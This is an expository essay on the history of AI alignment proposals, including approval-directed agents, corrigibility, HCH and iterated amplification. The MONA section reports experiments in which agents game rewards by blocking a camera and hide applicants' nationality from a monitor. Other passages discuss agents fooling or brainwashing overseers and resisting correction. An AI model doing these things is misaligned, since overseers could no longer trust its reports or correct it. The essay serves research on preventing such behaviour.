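Suppose a person in some job would do something disastrous once in a million decisions. An agent that copies the person faithfully is equally likely to do it. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top 1 per cent of the person's possible actions, ranked by predicted approval and weighted by how likely the person is to take them. This can make the disaster at most 100 times as likely, or one in 10,000. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action has no such limit, and it chooses the disaster every time if the disaster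 has the highest score.

Carey's objection therefore hardly affects an imitation learner that samples from what its user would do, but it applies directly to approval-directed agents and to narrow value learners that maximise. Yudkowsky made the same point to Christiano by predicting how their argument would go. Christiano would write down a design, and Yudkowsky would ask whether the machine, while predicting Christiano's approval correctly, would seek out a proposal that he would approve by mistake and that would kill him.

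Christiano conceded part of this. He thought a learned filter could catch most instructions that a person would vigorously object to, as long as nothing was searching for instructions that would get past it. If something did search for them, "then indeed something may go wrong." He expected designers to avoid building such a search, so the dispute was partly about whether they could.

The complaint recurred in several forms, a number of which IssaRice collected in *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of notes on a machine-learning wiki. One is that maximising approval still means taking whichever action has the highest score, so an approval-directed agent may be a goal-directed agent whose goal is approval. Another is that the best way to predict an overseer may involve goal-directed reasoning inside the agent, which could eventually override the approval rule. Christiano accepted elsewhere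 that predicting an intelligent person probably requires something goal-directed.

The most specific reply that IssaRice attributes to Christiano is that the agent searches over single actions, not sequences. Brainwashing an overseer takes many steps, and each one would need high approval by itself. IssaRice noticed a weakness in this reply, which depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes treated "help me stay in control" as a single action, and an action that large could include a multi-step plan.

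Another reply is that the agent relies on its overseer's present judgment. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains this with a comparison, taken from the researcher Abram Demski, to an agent that can rewrite its own goal function. If the agent simply wants the function to output a high number, it will edit the function. If it judges every plan with its current function, editing the function looks like a bad plan because it does nothing for the current goal. Asking the present Hugh, the human overseer, to judge a plan to brainwash him applies the same remedy. This removes the agent's reason to tamper with him later, but he could still approve something by mistake.

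Alex Turner and Rohin Shah had the same dispute years later. Turner held that training an agent to get high marks from an evaluator also trains it to think up ways of getting marks, including studying how the evaluator works. An agent that cared directly about diamonds, for example, would not get that practice. Shah replied that both agents choose plans using some internal evaluation, so both rely on it to detect plans that exploit it, and that Turner had not explained how to make an agent care about the right thing in the first place. In the end, Shah rated both approaches hard and Turner thought the approval-based one was much harder, but neither had measurements to support his estimate.

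### The burrito and the pink cars

Yudkowsky's own suggestion for a first powerful system was task-based AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It would carry out limited tasks that people set, and the people would remain responsible for choosing tasks with good results. This is Bostrom's genie with added precautions. The system avoids unnecessary side effects, tells its users about any large effects it expects, and waits for them to check.

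Yudkowsky and Christiano compared the two ideas in a long exchange on Arbital. If a user asks for all the cars to be painted pink, Christiano's agent treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. So it favours steps that paint a car and avoids those with huge side effects, because the user would object to them. Yudkowsky wanted designers to build in the caution directly. He thought it would plausibly be a lot easier to have a machine make a burrito cautiously than to have it predict what people would think of the long-term effects of machine-made burritos on society. Christiano doubted that "avoid harm" could be a usable instruction unless the machine predicted what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky agreed that a naive rule to minimise impact could be disastrous, since a machine might reorganise the whole universe to follow it.

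Christiano had two further arguments. One was about the human labor that genies require. A genie needs a person for every decision of any length, and if that person consults other genies before deciding, those genies need people to direct them too. If each human decision drew on ten genies, and each genie needed one human decision, the third layer below the original decision would contain 1,000 human decisions.

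His other argument was that anyone with a safe genie could convert it into an act-based agent. As in the human in the counterfactual loop, the system would decide at random whether to ask a person what to do. It would rarely ask, and would otherwise act on its prediction of the answer. Yudkowsky mostly accepted that this would work with a good enough predictor. But he thought the genies people should build first would not be able to predict humans reliably at the most critical moments, which was why they would need humans.

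The dispute reflected a deeper disagreement about method. Christiano wanted to turn as much of the problem as possible into something a machine could learn. This would make vague philosophical questions precise, and he noted that hand-written rules had a poor record against learning. He considered it an empirical question which parts would be hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried that nobody could settle that question in time. If small systems misbehaved, Christiano could say better predictors would fix the problem, and if they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say the tests had been too similar to the training. Yudkowsky didn't object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

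### A ravine instead of a balance beam

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives his fullest account of why small errors need not be fatal. He used the word for a general disposition to help people find out whether they have built the right AI, correct its mistakes, understand what it is doing, and stay in control of it and of their resources. Researchers had mostly used it for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch.

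Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any system with a goal will protect that goal from modification, because a system given a different goal would not achieve the original one. Other researchers therefore looked for special incentives that would make an agent accept correction. Christiano thought an act-based agent needed no such incentives, because it would let its overseer turn it off just as it would carry out any of the overseer's other wishes, such as a request for coffee.

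He contrasted this with an agent that accepts correction only as a means to an end. Suppose an agent has nearly the same long-term values as its overseer and lets itself be corrected because this usually serves those values. As soon as their values differ, so that correction would work against something the agent cares about, the two become opponents. A small error in values thus destroys the agent's corrigibility, whereas an act-based agent that is slightly wrong about its overseer's preferences should still predict that she wants the button to work.

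Christiano also argued that a goal-directed agent will prefer to build successors that share its own preferences, so any mistake in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent will instead prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it knows them only approximately, because it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. He concluded that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents that start anywhere near it move closer. He compared AI development on the usual view to walking along a balance beam, and on his own view to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

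This also changed what designers would have to settle beforehand. An autonomous agent with a faulty rule for handling a problem such as tiny chances of enormous payoffs might keep the rule forever, because it would judge the rule by the rule's own standards and find nothing wrong. An act-based agent could have the same faulty rule and still defer to people who later worked out a better one. Christiano considered this a central advantage and said that nobody had given a strong response to it. He admitted that a bad rule could still do damage in the meantime.

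Christiano pointed out some of the weaknesses in his ravine argument. Some small changes to an agent would surely end its corrigibility, so designers have to build agents that are unlikely to change in those ways. Learned corrigibility can also fail in situations unlike the agent's training, and he relied on other techniques, chiefly training on deliberately difficult cases, to prevent that. Yudkowsky feared that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then reconsider the principle of corrigibility once it was more intelligent and draw extreme conclusions. Christiano answered that the principle would shape how the agent reasoned, rather than being a statement for it to reconsider.

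Later critics rejected different parts of the argument. Max Harms, who proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, agreed that a nearly corrigible system would help people make it more corrigible, but denied that training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences would make it corrigible to begin with. Another critic doubted that the basin existed, and imagined an AI that helps its user but also cares about a second person. The AI resolves to keep helping the user unless the user someday tries to hurt that person. This exception seems harmless and may never apply, but it means the AI is no longer corrigible. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story with a very human protagonist, but thought the same was true of the argument for the basin.

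### One-step approval in practice

MONA, the one-step approval training method that Farquhar and colleagues published in January 2025, is the closest anyone has come to testing these claims experimentally. It addresses what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy of at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The weak tests in the programming task are an example.

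"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent's incentives stop at the current step. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so a trained model might still have acquired longer-term plans in some other way.

In the loan task, the model could reveal an applicant's nationality through a subtle shift in tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, wanted to borrow $5,000. The model summarised her finances as sound. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model called the same margin extremely low and in need of careful consideration. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality,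 but it still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so pressure from the monitor may explain less of the hiding than the set-up suggests.

*Camera Dropbox*, their third environment, is a small grid on which an agent has to push a box into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. If the agent first pushes one box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and score nearly 2. The published version allows 50 moves, which subtract at most 0.5, so cheating always scores higher than the honest solution. But blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, so an agent has no reason to do it if it looks one step ahead and gets its approval from an overseer who has the honest solution in mind.

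The researchers then varied how far ahead the agent optimised. With a short horizon and good approval, it did the task honestly, but with a longer horizon it learned to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which it did well without cheating. This supports Christiano's claim that a rough model of the overseer can be enough, but only for random errors. Carey's objection was about errors that a search finds and exploits, and a test with random noise on a small grid is little evidence about those.

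How much performance MONA loses depends on the measure, since the programming model lost reward but wrote better programs. In the loan task, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision only 70 per cent of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality had to score lower than one that used it. MONA reached roughly the highest score possible without nationality. Its real disadvantage would appear where a surprising strategy is a good one, as with AlphaGo's move, but none of the three environments contained such a case. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that looks up each expected test answer and prints it.

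How much the agent can achieve also depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list the options in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive option is for the overseer to estimate how useful the step will be to the agent, which is easier than planning the whole task. The overseer could also rely on a better predictor, such as a prediction market, where people bet on results. But traders in the loan task might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and bid up the price without telling anyone why. In the last option, the overseer waits for the outcome and bases the reward on it, as in ordinary training. Designers can therefore choose how far to go in Christiano's trade-off between safety and the user's foresight.

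The team thought monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them. But they warned against training a model to satisfy its monitor, which they compared to using a weak antibiotic that leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

Heath's follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), examined where approval comes from. Heath first checked the original team's published data for agents built on neural networks. After ordinary training, 91.5 per cent of episodes ended in cheating and 7.7 per cent in the intended behaviour. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned version, in which two models estimated how likely an action was to lead to honest success and to cheating, and the reward was the difference between the estimates. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task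 as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

Heath attributes the failures to too little training, which is plausible because that agent trained for 1,536 steps and the original ones for about a million, some 650 times as many. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Nobody has yet shown a learned overseer that matches the perfect one in both honesty and competence.

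### What replaced the reset

Act-based agents drop *answers only*, *confinement* and *narrow output*, as Arthur did. They also drop *comparison of separate oracles*. Christiano expected users to consult other act-based agents, but did not require those agents to be different or to work separately. *Random checking* remains where a design consults a real person on a random sample of decisions, as Christiano's converted genie does.

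Armstrong and O'Rorke's *reset* wiped the oracle's memory and rewarded it for one question at a time. The short horizon that replaces it keeps only the reward rule, so information can pass from one step to the next, as it did through the loan summary. This is safe only if the overseer fixes the reward for a step before seeing what follows. Armstrong and O'Rorke had reached the same condition with two oracles that each supplied half of an answer. In the MONA experiment, the cheating returned when the overseer approved the summary only after the loan decision.

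MONA uses a modified form of *counterfactual scoring*. The oracle was scored against the facts, and only when nobody had read its answer. In MONA, an overseer reads the proposed action and scores it without waiting for the facts. Neither system gains from the effects of its output on the world, but MONA's agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

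## HCH, an imagined tree of human question-answerers, 2016

Christiano's agents all depended on what Hugh would say after long reflection with plenty of help, a judgment nobody had made. To define it, Christiano had to specify who the helpers were and who helped them. He posted an answer on 29 January 2016, and LessWrong reprinted it in 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH*.

Hugh has a question-answering machine. Whatever he asks it, the machine returns the answer that Hugh himself would give if he had the same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults a copy of Hugh, and so on. Christiano called the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with the idea of a recursive acronym. If M is the machine, and H(Q, M) is what Hugh answers to question Q when he can consult M, then HCH is a machine for which

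M(Q) = H(Q, M)

for every question Q. Nobody can build this. It needs perfect imitations of a person in unlimited numbers, and Hugh's clock has to stop while he waits for a reply.

### How the recursion ends

Readers of the post soon asked how the process could produce an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does each copy, and none of them does any work. The definition doesn't specify how Hugh should use the machine, so the result depends on his strategy. One commenter proposed that Hugh answer any question he can and split the rest into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it with three lemmas, and ask for each one separately. The copy working on the first lemma might ask for three smaller ones. Hugh can also attach a note saying how many times he has already divided the question, and a copy can reply that it made no progress.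 The method is wasteful, since different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

Even then, the equation may have more than one solution. If Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, every possible machine satisfies it. Another commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to the next person. A machine that always returned this answer would also imitate Hugh correctly, because Hugh would return it too after reading it. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if the chain of questions need not end, and that somebody has to rule out the bad ones.

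### Laser eye surgery, two levels down

Suppose Hugh asks, "Should I have laser eye surgery?" and includes his age and prescription. The first copy of Hugh has an hour and knows little about eyes, so it asks three questions:

- How likely is the operation to give someone with this prescription good sight without glasses, and for how long?
- What can go wrong, and how much would it matter to someone who drives at night?
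- What would glasses or contact lenses cost over the same years, in money and nuisance?

Each question goes to a fresh copy of Hugh, who doesn't see the original question. The copy that has to find out what can go wrong asks three more questions: which complications patients report, how often each lasts longer than a year, and which affect night vision. The copies that receive them can answer in a line or two. The copy above them combines their answers into a short warning about glare, and the first copy weighs that against the benefits and costs.

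In this version, which researchers now call weak HCH, copies exchange only ordinary text. If the first copy forgets to mention night driving, the copy below cannot find out about it. Christiano later described strong HCH, in which Hugh can hold a conversation with a copy and send pointers, labels that stand for a piece of data or another copy. Hugh could then give the copy a pointer to another copy that has read his medical history, and it could ask that other copy about his driving.

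*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that later tested such schemes with real people, explains why pointers matter. Without them, Hugh could not ask for a million-item list to be sorted, because he could not read the list. Pointers let each copy of Hugh open only the part it needs and pass the rest on unopened. Pointers can also refer to copies. Each reply comes with a new pointer to the copy as it is after the exchange, while the old pointer still leads to the copy as it was before it, so Hugh can return to an earlier point in a conversation and ask something else.

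Nobody can rewind a real person like this. Ought suggested giving the written record of the conversation to a different worker, which loses whatever the first worker thought but didn't write down.

### 121 people, and a billion

Suppose the surgery question branches in threes for four further levels. The tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people. If each person errs 1 per cent of the time, independently, and any error makes the final answer wrong, the final answer is right with probability 0.99^121, or about 30 per cent. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability is about 89 per cent.

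The assumption that any error is fatal is too harsh for many questions. The first copy may notice that one of its three answers makes no sense, and a slightly wrong price for contact lenses would hardly affect the decision. But the assumption is close to true for a proof, where one false lemma can invalidate everything that depends on it. Larger trees therefore need more reliable answers, as Ought also concluded. One remedy, which Christiano used in iterated amplification, is to repeat questions and take a majority vote.

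In the discussion of Christiano's post, a commenter asked what HCH could do with a much larger tree, one with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person. That makes about 1.1 billion people doing some three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that they might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if they could use pointers, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted this because nobody can become fluent in calculus in a day, and asked what the people at each level would be doing all day. The thread contains no reply. A new physicist needs years to absorb the subject, and nobody in this tree has more than a day, so the understanding would have to be in the notes people pass to one another.

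### A definition, a target and a kind of computer

People disagree about HCH partly because they use it for different purposes, which *Epistemology of HCH* separates.

Christiano introduced HCH as a definition of considered judgment. He called it the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. In an earlier version, he defined his considered judgment of a question as whatever he would conclude after working on it for a few days with all the usual tools and an oracle that instantly told him his considered judgment of any other question. Nobody can observe such judgments, so the definition can only be tested against people's intuitions, for example that a considered judgment draws on many points of view and does not change without new information. Yudkowsky had proposed a rival called coherent extrapolated volition, which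 is roughly what people would want if they knew all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood their own biases. HCH is more specific because it also describes a procedure that would produce the answer.

That procedure can also serve as a target for training. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an early version of the post, points out that nobody can train a system on the ideal tree's ratings, because nobody can obtain them. Christiano therefore defined three versions that someone could build. In the first, a learning program predicts what a person would say after consulting that same program. In the second, a program looks for the answer that such a person would rate highest. In the third, a prediction market forecasts what the person will say. None of these can be more capable than the program or market it runs on. Christiano thought the second could probably match its program's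 abilities, but that the other two probably could not match those of their program or market. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, predicts that his AI assistants will think roughly in ways that an HCH would approve.

A tree of predicted Hughs also differs from the ideal because its copies can contradict each other about facts that Hugh knows. If the program does not know Hugh's favourite colour, it may predict blue for one copy and green for another. This probably does little harm, since people with slightly different tastes can work together.

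One can treat HCH as a kind of computer by replacing Hugh with a simple program and asking what a tree of such programs could compute.

### What the tree could compute

Evan Hubinger did this in July 2020, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. A complexity class is a set of problems that a computer can solve within some limit on time or memory that depends on the length of the question. Hubinger assumed that training works perfectly and that a human can reliably solve only the problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve fairly quickly. He counted a class as within a scheme's reach if the human has some strategy that makes the trained model answer every question in the class correctly.

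He first placed weak HCH at PSPACE. Later the same month, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he corrected this to EXP, which is at least as large. Each class in the table contains those above it.

| Class | What it contains | How far each scheme gets |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a power of the question's length, such as sorting a list | A model that only copies one human |
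| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with that much memory, however long it takes | Weak HCH in Hubinger's first proof |
| EXP | Problems a computer can solve in exponentially many steps, such as perfect play in chess on boards of any size | Weak HCH after the correction |
| R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program always settles in finite time | Strong HCH |

Each proof has the tree simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. In the first version, a copy of Hugh receives a description of the whole tape, carries out one step and passes the new description to the next copy. The description has to be short enough for a person to read, which limits the computer's memory.

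In the corrected version, no copy sees the whole tape. For example, a copy asked which symbol is at position 40 after step 1,000,000 needs only a few facts about step 999,999, so it asks other copies for those. The questions stay short even when the number of steps is enormous, since a million takes only seven digits to write. With strong HCH, a copy can follow pointers to the piece of tape it needs, so the tape can be any length.

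These are lower bounds, so the schemes might do better. However, the proofs assume perfect answers and do not count the work needed to produce them. If each copy in the corrected version had to ask its questions afresh, simulating just 40 steps would take more than a trillion copies.

Commenters argued about what such results mean. One suggested that they undermine the case for safety. If no physical machine can solve problems far beyond P, this commenter argued, then nobody can build the perfectly trained system, and arguments about how it behaves do not apply to the systems people do build. Another replied that perfect training is still worth studying, just as engineers trust a learning method more if someone has proved that it would find the best policy given unlimited data. The same commenter doubted that P describes what people can do. A person can solve small versions of puzzles that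 get very hard as they grow, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, though that problem is in P. Hubinger thought it reasonable to read the proofs as something like analogies, useful for comparing the power of different proposals. That seems right, and it makes the proofs weak evidence about whether a tree of real people could advise anyone on surgery.

### Where the tree could go wrong

Wei Dai pointed out that some knowledge can't be divided among the tree's copies of a person. A radiologist who learned to spot tumours by looking at whole scans can use that skill only on whole scans. If each copy of her sees a few square millimetres and writes a sentence about them, the tree may never recognise the tumour. Letting each copy see more would help, but a larger input also has more room for something that misleads her.

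The misleading input could come from within the tree. One critic imagined a copy far down that ignores its task and instead makes a stirring argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The copy above is convinced and passes the message on. In an enormous tree this would happen often, and the messages most likely to reach the top would be the most persuasive, whether or not they were true. This could happen even if Hugh had good intentions, as long as he was occasionally wrong and occasionally persuasive. Ought's design offers a partial defence by having a group of copies examine a suspicious message in small pieces, so that none of them reads all of it. This protects the copies by giving up the kind of knowledge that Dai was worried about losing.

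Critics have also compared HCH to a bureaucracy. Intelligence agencies exist to answer questions from the people at the top, and they do not seem to work better than other offices. The comparison is imperfect, because copies of Hugh have no careers or departments to protect, but in both cases nobody sees the whole of the work. Ought considered letting copies inspect the complete record of the tree, but noted a circularity, since a tree that cannot yet solve hard problems may not be able to understand a record that large.

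*The tree may not do what Hugh would want.* *Epistemology of HCH* applies Joe Collman's argument about debate to HCH. If Hugh is altruistic and knows that a powerful process will act on his answer, he may decide that a cure for cancer matters more than the question he was asked, and give that instead. The good character that makes Hugh suitable to copy would then make HCH bad at answering questions. Christiano saw a related tension between safety and ability, because a more cautious Hugh would be more likely to stay true to his own interests but would get less done. He left open whether a prudent person could be both safe and capable. Letting one real person think for 10,000 years might not be safer, because nobody knows what that person would come to believe.

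Dai's other doubts were about philosophy. He thought human reasoning too unreliable to be an obvious model for AI. For example, most professional decision theorists apparently favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which people who take only one box usually leave richer. He asked how a future historian would explain it if HCH turned out to be a good target anyway. More copies would give Hugh more time, but no new way to tell a sound philosophical argument from one that merely convinces him. Testing may never reveal a mistaken theory of what matters in the way that it reveals an engineer's mistake in a bridge.

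Dai therefore feared that AI would speed up technology more than philosophy, and that any damage to people's values in the meantime would probably be permanent. Rohin Shah was more optimistic, though he admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism. He argued that AI trained on human writing might end up with a human-like mix of abilities, including philosophy, and that people could work on the problem later with a corrigible AI's help. Dai accepted that AI might acquire philosophical ability in the same mysterious way humans had, but thought it risky to count on this, since people might be unable to tell whether such an AI was helping or misleading them.

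### Who answers the questions

Some of these disagreements depend on what kind of person one imagines at each point in the tree. William Saunders described three possibilities in "HCH is not just Mechanical Turk" (2019).

In the simplest picture of HCH, a worker called Bob takes a question from Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, thinks briefly, and either answers it or asks further questions. On this view, the tree is safe because Bob means well, thinks in human ways and writes in plain language that others can check. Saunders thought this argument incomplete because it gives no reason to expect that a tree of well-meaning Bobs would never accidentally hand control to an unsafe process.

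In one extreme version of HCH, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that they claim cover all human reasoning, with subquestions for each and code to combine the answers. The "human" is then a lookup table. The system's safety depends on the team's knowledge, their proofs and how well the table performs in tests.

In the case between these, Alice's team writes a manual on how to divide questions safely, and Bob studies and follows it while the team monitors his work. Bob is needed only because the table would be too large to write. Saunders compared this to translation, where nobody can list the German version of every ten-word English sentence but a trained person can translate any of them.

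A drawback of the stronger versions came up in the comments. Christiano's approach had appealed to some people because it would learn to reason as humans do, without researchers having to find and solve every important problem beforehand. With a table, they would have to do that work after all. Saunders largely agreed, but thought the table could still be sturdier than a short formal theory because it could include many more precautions, such as extra entries for misspelt questions and a thousand sanity checks. Bob could also cope with a typing error that the table had missed. But the more the tree's safety depends on Alice's manual, the less anyone can learn from HCH about what a good judgment is, because HCH is then mostly a way of applying judgments that Alice's team has already made.

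### Limits on each copy, none on the tree

Each copy of Hugh works under conditions closer to an oracle's than Arthur's were. It gives *answers only*, and in weak HCH it also has a complete *reset*, because it starts fresh, deals with one question and disappears. The reset is weaker in strong HCH, where a conversation can continue. Copies are also in *confinement*, unless the designers let them search the web, as Ought considered. *Narrow output* applies only loosely, because messages are short but can contain anything, including pointers to any amount of data.

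The definition involves no grading, so it includes neither *counterfactual scoring* nor *random checking*. *Comparison of separate oracles* is impossible inside the tree because every copy is the same person. The 30 per cent figure depends on people making mistakes independently, but a second copy of Hugh would often repeat the first copy's mistake.

Limits on each copy do not restrict the tree as a whole, which can have any number of copies and gives its final answer to a person who may act on it. Armstrong wanted the reset to prevent a series of harmless answers from adding up to a plan, but HCH can outperform Hugh only by combining small answers.

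## Iterated amplification, 2016–2021

Nobody can build HCH, but a training process might approximate the tree one level at a time. Christiano proposed such a process, called ALBA, on 23 February 2016, less than four weeks after his post on HCH. By 2018 he had reworked it into iterated amplification. Both versions use a weak AI system to help train a slightly stronger one, which then helps train the next.

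### Fast agents, slow overseers

ALBA alternates between fast agents (A1, A2 and so on) and slow overseers (B0, B1 and so on). B0 is a human, Hugh, who trains A1 by rating its decisions. A1 is no smarter than Hugh but much faster, so many copies of it can work together on one problem for a long time. Those copies form B1, which trains A2, and copies of A2 then form B2.

Christiano's case for safety rested on two lemmas:

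- If an overseer is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what Hugh wants, and is smarter than the agent it trains, the agent comes out aligned.
- If an agent is aligned, a group of its copies working together is aligned too.

Hugh is aligned with himself, so A1 is aligned by the first lemma, and B1 is therefore aligned by the second. Applying the two lemmas in turn extends the result to every later level of the sequence. Because this is an induction, a failure at any level undermines the argument for every level above it.

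Christiano considered the step from overseer to agent the weakest. Even if the overseer is smarter overall, the agent may notice something the overseer has missed. Suppose A5 manages a company's money and finds a transfer that looks profitable only because the loss appears next year. If B4 overlooks the loss, it rates the transfer highly and A5 learns to make more transfers like it. To prevent this, the overseer needs access to what the agent knows. Providing that access is the problem of informed oversight.

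The last agent in the sequence acts in the world, as Arthur does. During training, though, the overseer rates each decision on its own, so an agent gains nothing by using one decision to get a better rating on a later one.

Christiano also wrote the scheme out as a computer program in *alba*, a public code repository, to specify exactly how the parts fitted together. The program used mocked-up AI systems in place of real ones. He described the system as theoretical for the time being and listed several "deal-breaking problems" with it.

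### Amplify, distill, repeat

Ajeya Cotra's guest post on Christiano's blog, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), summarises the scheme in a more general form, which has four steps:

1. Start with a fast agent A, which may know nothing.
2. Amplify it. A human H takes a question, divides it into smaller ones, gives those to copies of A, and combines their answers.
3. Distill the result. Train a new fast agent to do directly what H and the copies did slowly together.
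4. Put the new agent in the place of A and return to step 2.

In symbols, A_{n+1} = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n)).

The starting agent can be useless because H can ignore it and answer alone, so the first round produces an agent that copies an unaided person. If H asks three smaller questions in every later round, the second round's agent approximates a person with three assistants. The fifth round's agent approximates the tree of 121 people who considered laser eye surgery, but it answers in a single step. Without distillation, each extra level would roughly triple the work.

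The version tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) differs from ALBA in several ways. ALBA needed a human only at the bottom of the sequence, though it allowed people higher up. In the 2018 version, a human expert coordinates the copies throughout. A single agent improves continuously instead of being replaced by a series of successors. It answers questions instead of acting, and it learns by predicting its overseer's answers rather than maximising the overseer's ratings.

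In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano described an encouraging parallel with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go. The program's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure runs the network many times to find a better move than the network would suggest alone, and the network then learns to suggest that move immediately. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. The parallel is imperfect because the rules of Go determine who wins, so the program's improvement can always be measured. In iterated amplification, only H's way of dividing questions and combining answers defines a good answer.

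The distillation step can use imitation or reward. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines "imitative amplification", in which the model learns to give the answer that a human with access to the model would give. Hubinger combines it with "intermittent oversight", in which the human and the model together inspect the model whenever the training target changes. In distillation by reward, the human and copies of the agent rate the agent's answers, and the agent learns to earn high ratings.

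An agent trained by imitation copies its overseer's mistakes, so if the overseer gives a terrible answer one time in a hundred, the agent will too. An agent trained by reward still learns to avoid terrible answers when its overseer errs at random one time in a hundred, because those errors shift the average rating by only about 0.01. But in looking for high ratings, it will also find the answers its overseer overrates, as Carey had pointed out about act-based agents. Christiano and his co-authors used imitation in 2018 and suspected that many important applications would need reward.

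### Five puzzles

The 2018 experiments used puzzles simple enough for a computer to check. In each puzzle, the agent X received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them. A short program stood in for the human H and broke the questions down by a fixed rule.

| Task | Question | How H divides it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where does an item end up after up to 63 identical shuffles? | Follow it through half the shuffles, then through the other half | 7,000 |
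| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then find the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Pattern search | What do all the entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest route | How many steps is it from one point of a network to another? | Find the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
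| Finding a label | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains this point? | Find a point nearer the label, then ask about that one | 20,000 |

To find where an item goes after 13 shuffles, H asks X where it goes after 6, asks X where the item in that position goes after 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle. X answers at random at first. H can work out two or three shuffles without X by looking up one shuffle at a time, so X first learns to copy those answers. Once X is reliable on three shuffles, H can use it to answer questions about up to seven, which X learns next.

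H would be a bottleneck if it had to produce all the training data, so Christiano and colleagues trained another model, H′, to predict how H divides questions and combines answers. Four processes ran at once. H answered a sample of questions with X's help, H′ learned from those examples, H′ and X together answered many more questions, and X learned to give those answers directly.

To find the shortest route, H asked X for the first stop on the way, compared the suggestion with another candidate (sometimes a random neighbour), and kept whichever X estimated to be closer to the destination. When X was poor, this produced training data slightly better than X's own answers.

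X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed modestly more training steps at worst, and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised training used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H and no answers to the full questions. H did receive true answers to elementary questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item.

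The experiments show that training can stay stable when the target keeps changing and nobody supplies the final answers. They did not test the harder assumption, that a person can divide questions well, because a program with a perfect rule for dividing each puzzle took the human's place. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged this limitation and noted that a real designer would have to choose a set of training questions broad enough to include every smaller question produced by dividing the larger ones.

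They thought the assumption was plausible for real tasks, and illustrated it with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A person could ask copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks, divide the question of usefulness by route and passenger group, and then decide how to weigh the answers. Human organisations already outperform individuals this way. Copies of X could also work one after another if the task required it, and together they would only need to do slightly better than one copy alone.

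### Summaries of summaries

When Christiano and Amodei announced these results for OpenAI, they said they were working on more realistic problems and that later versions would probably use real human feedback. Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested the approach on a more realistic problem. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels.

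GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and judging a book's summary normally means reading the book. The team avoided both problems with a fixed procedure in which a program cut the book into passages, and the model summarised each one, then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, so three rounds of summarising summaries could cover hundreds of thousands of words.

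People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned to write the kind they preferred. They judged each higher-level summary only against the lower-level summaries it was based on. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

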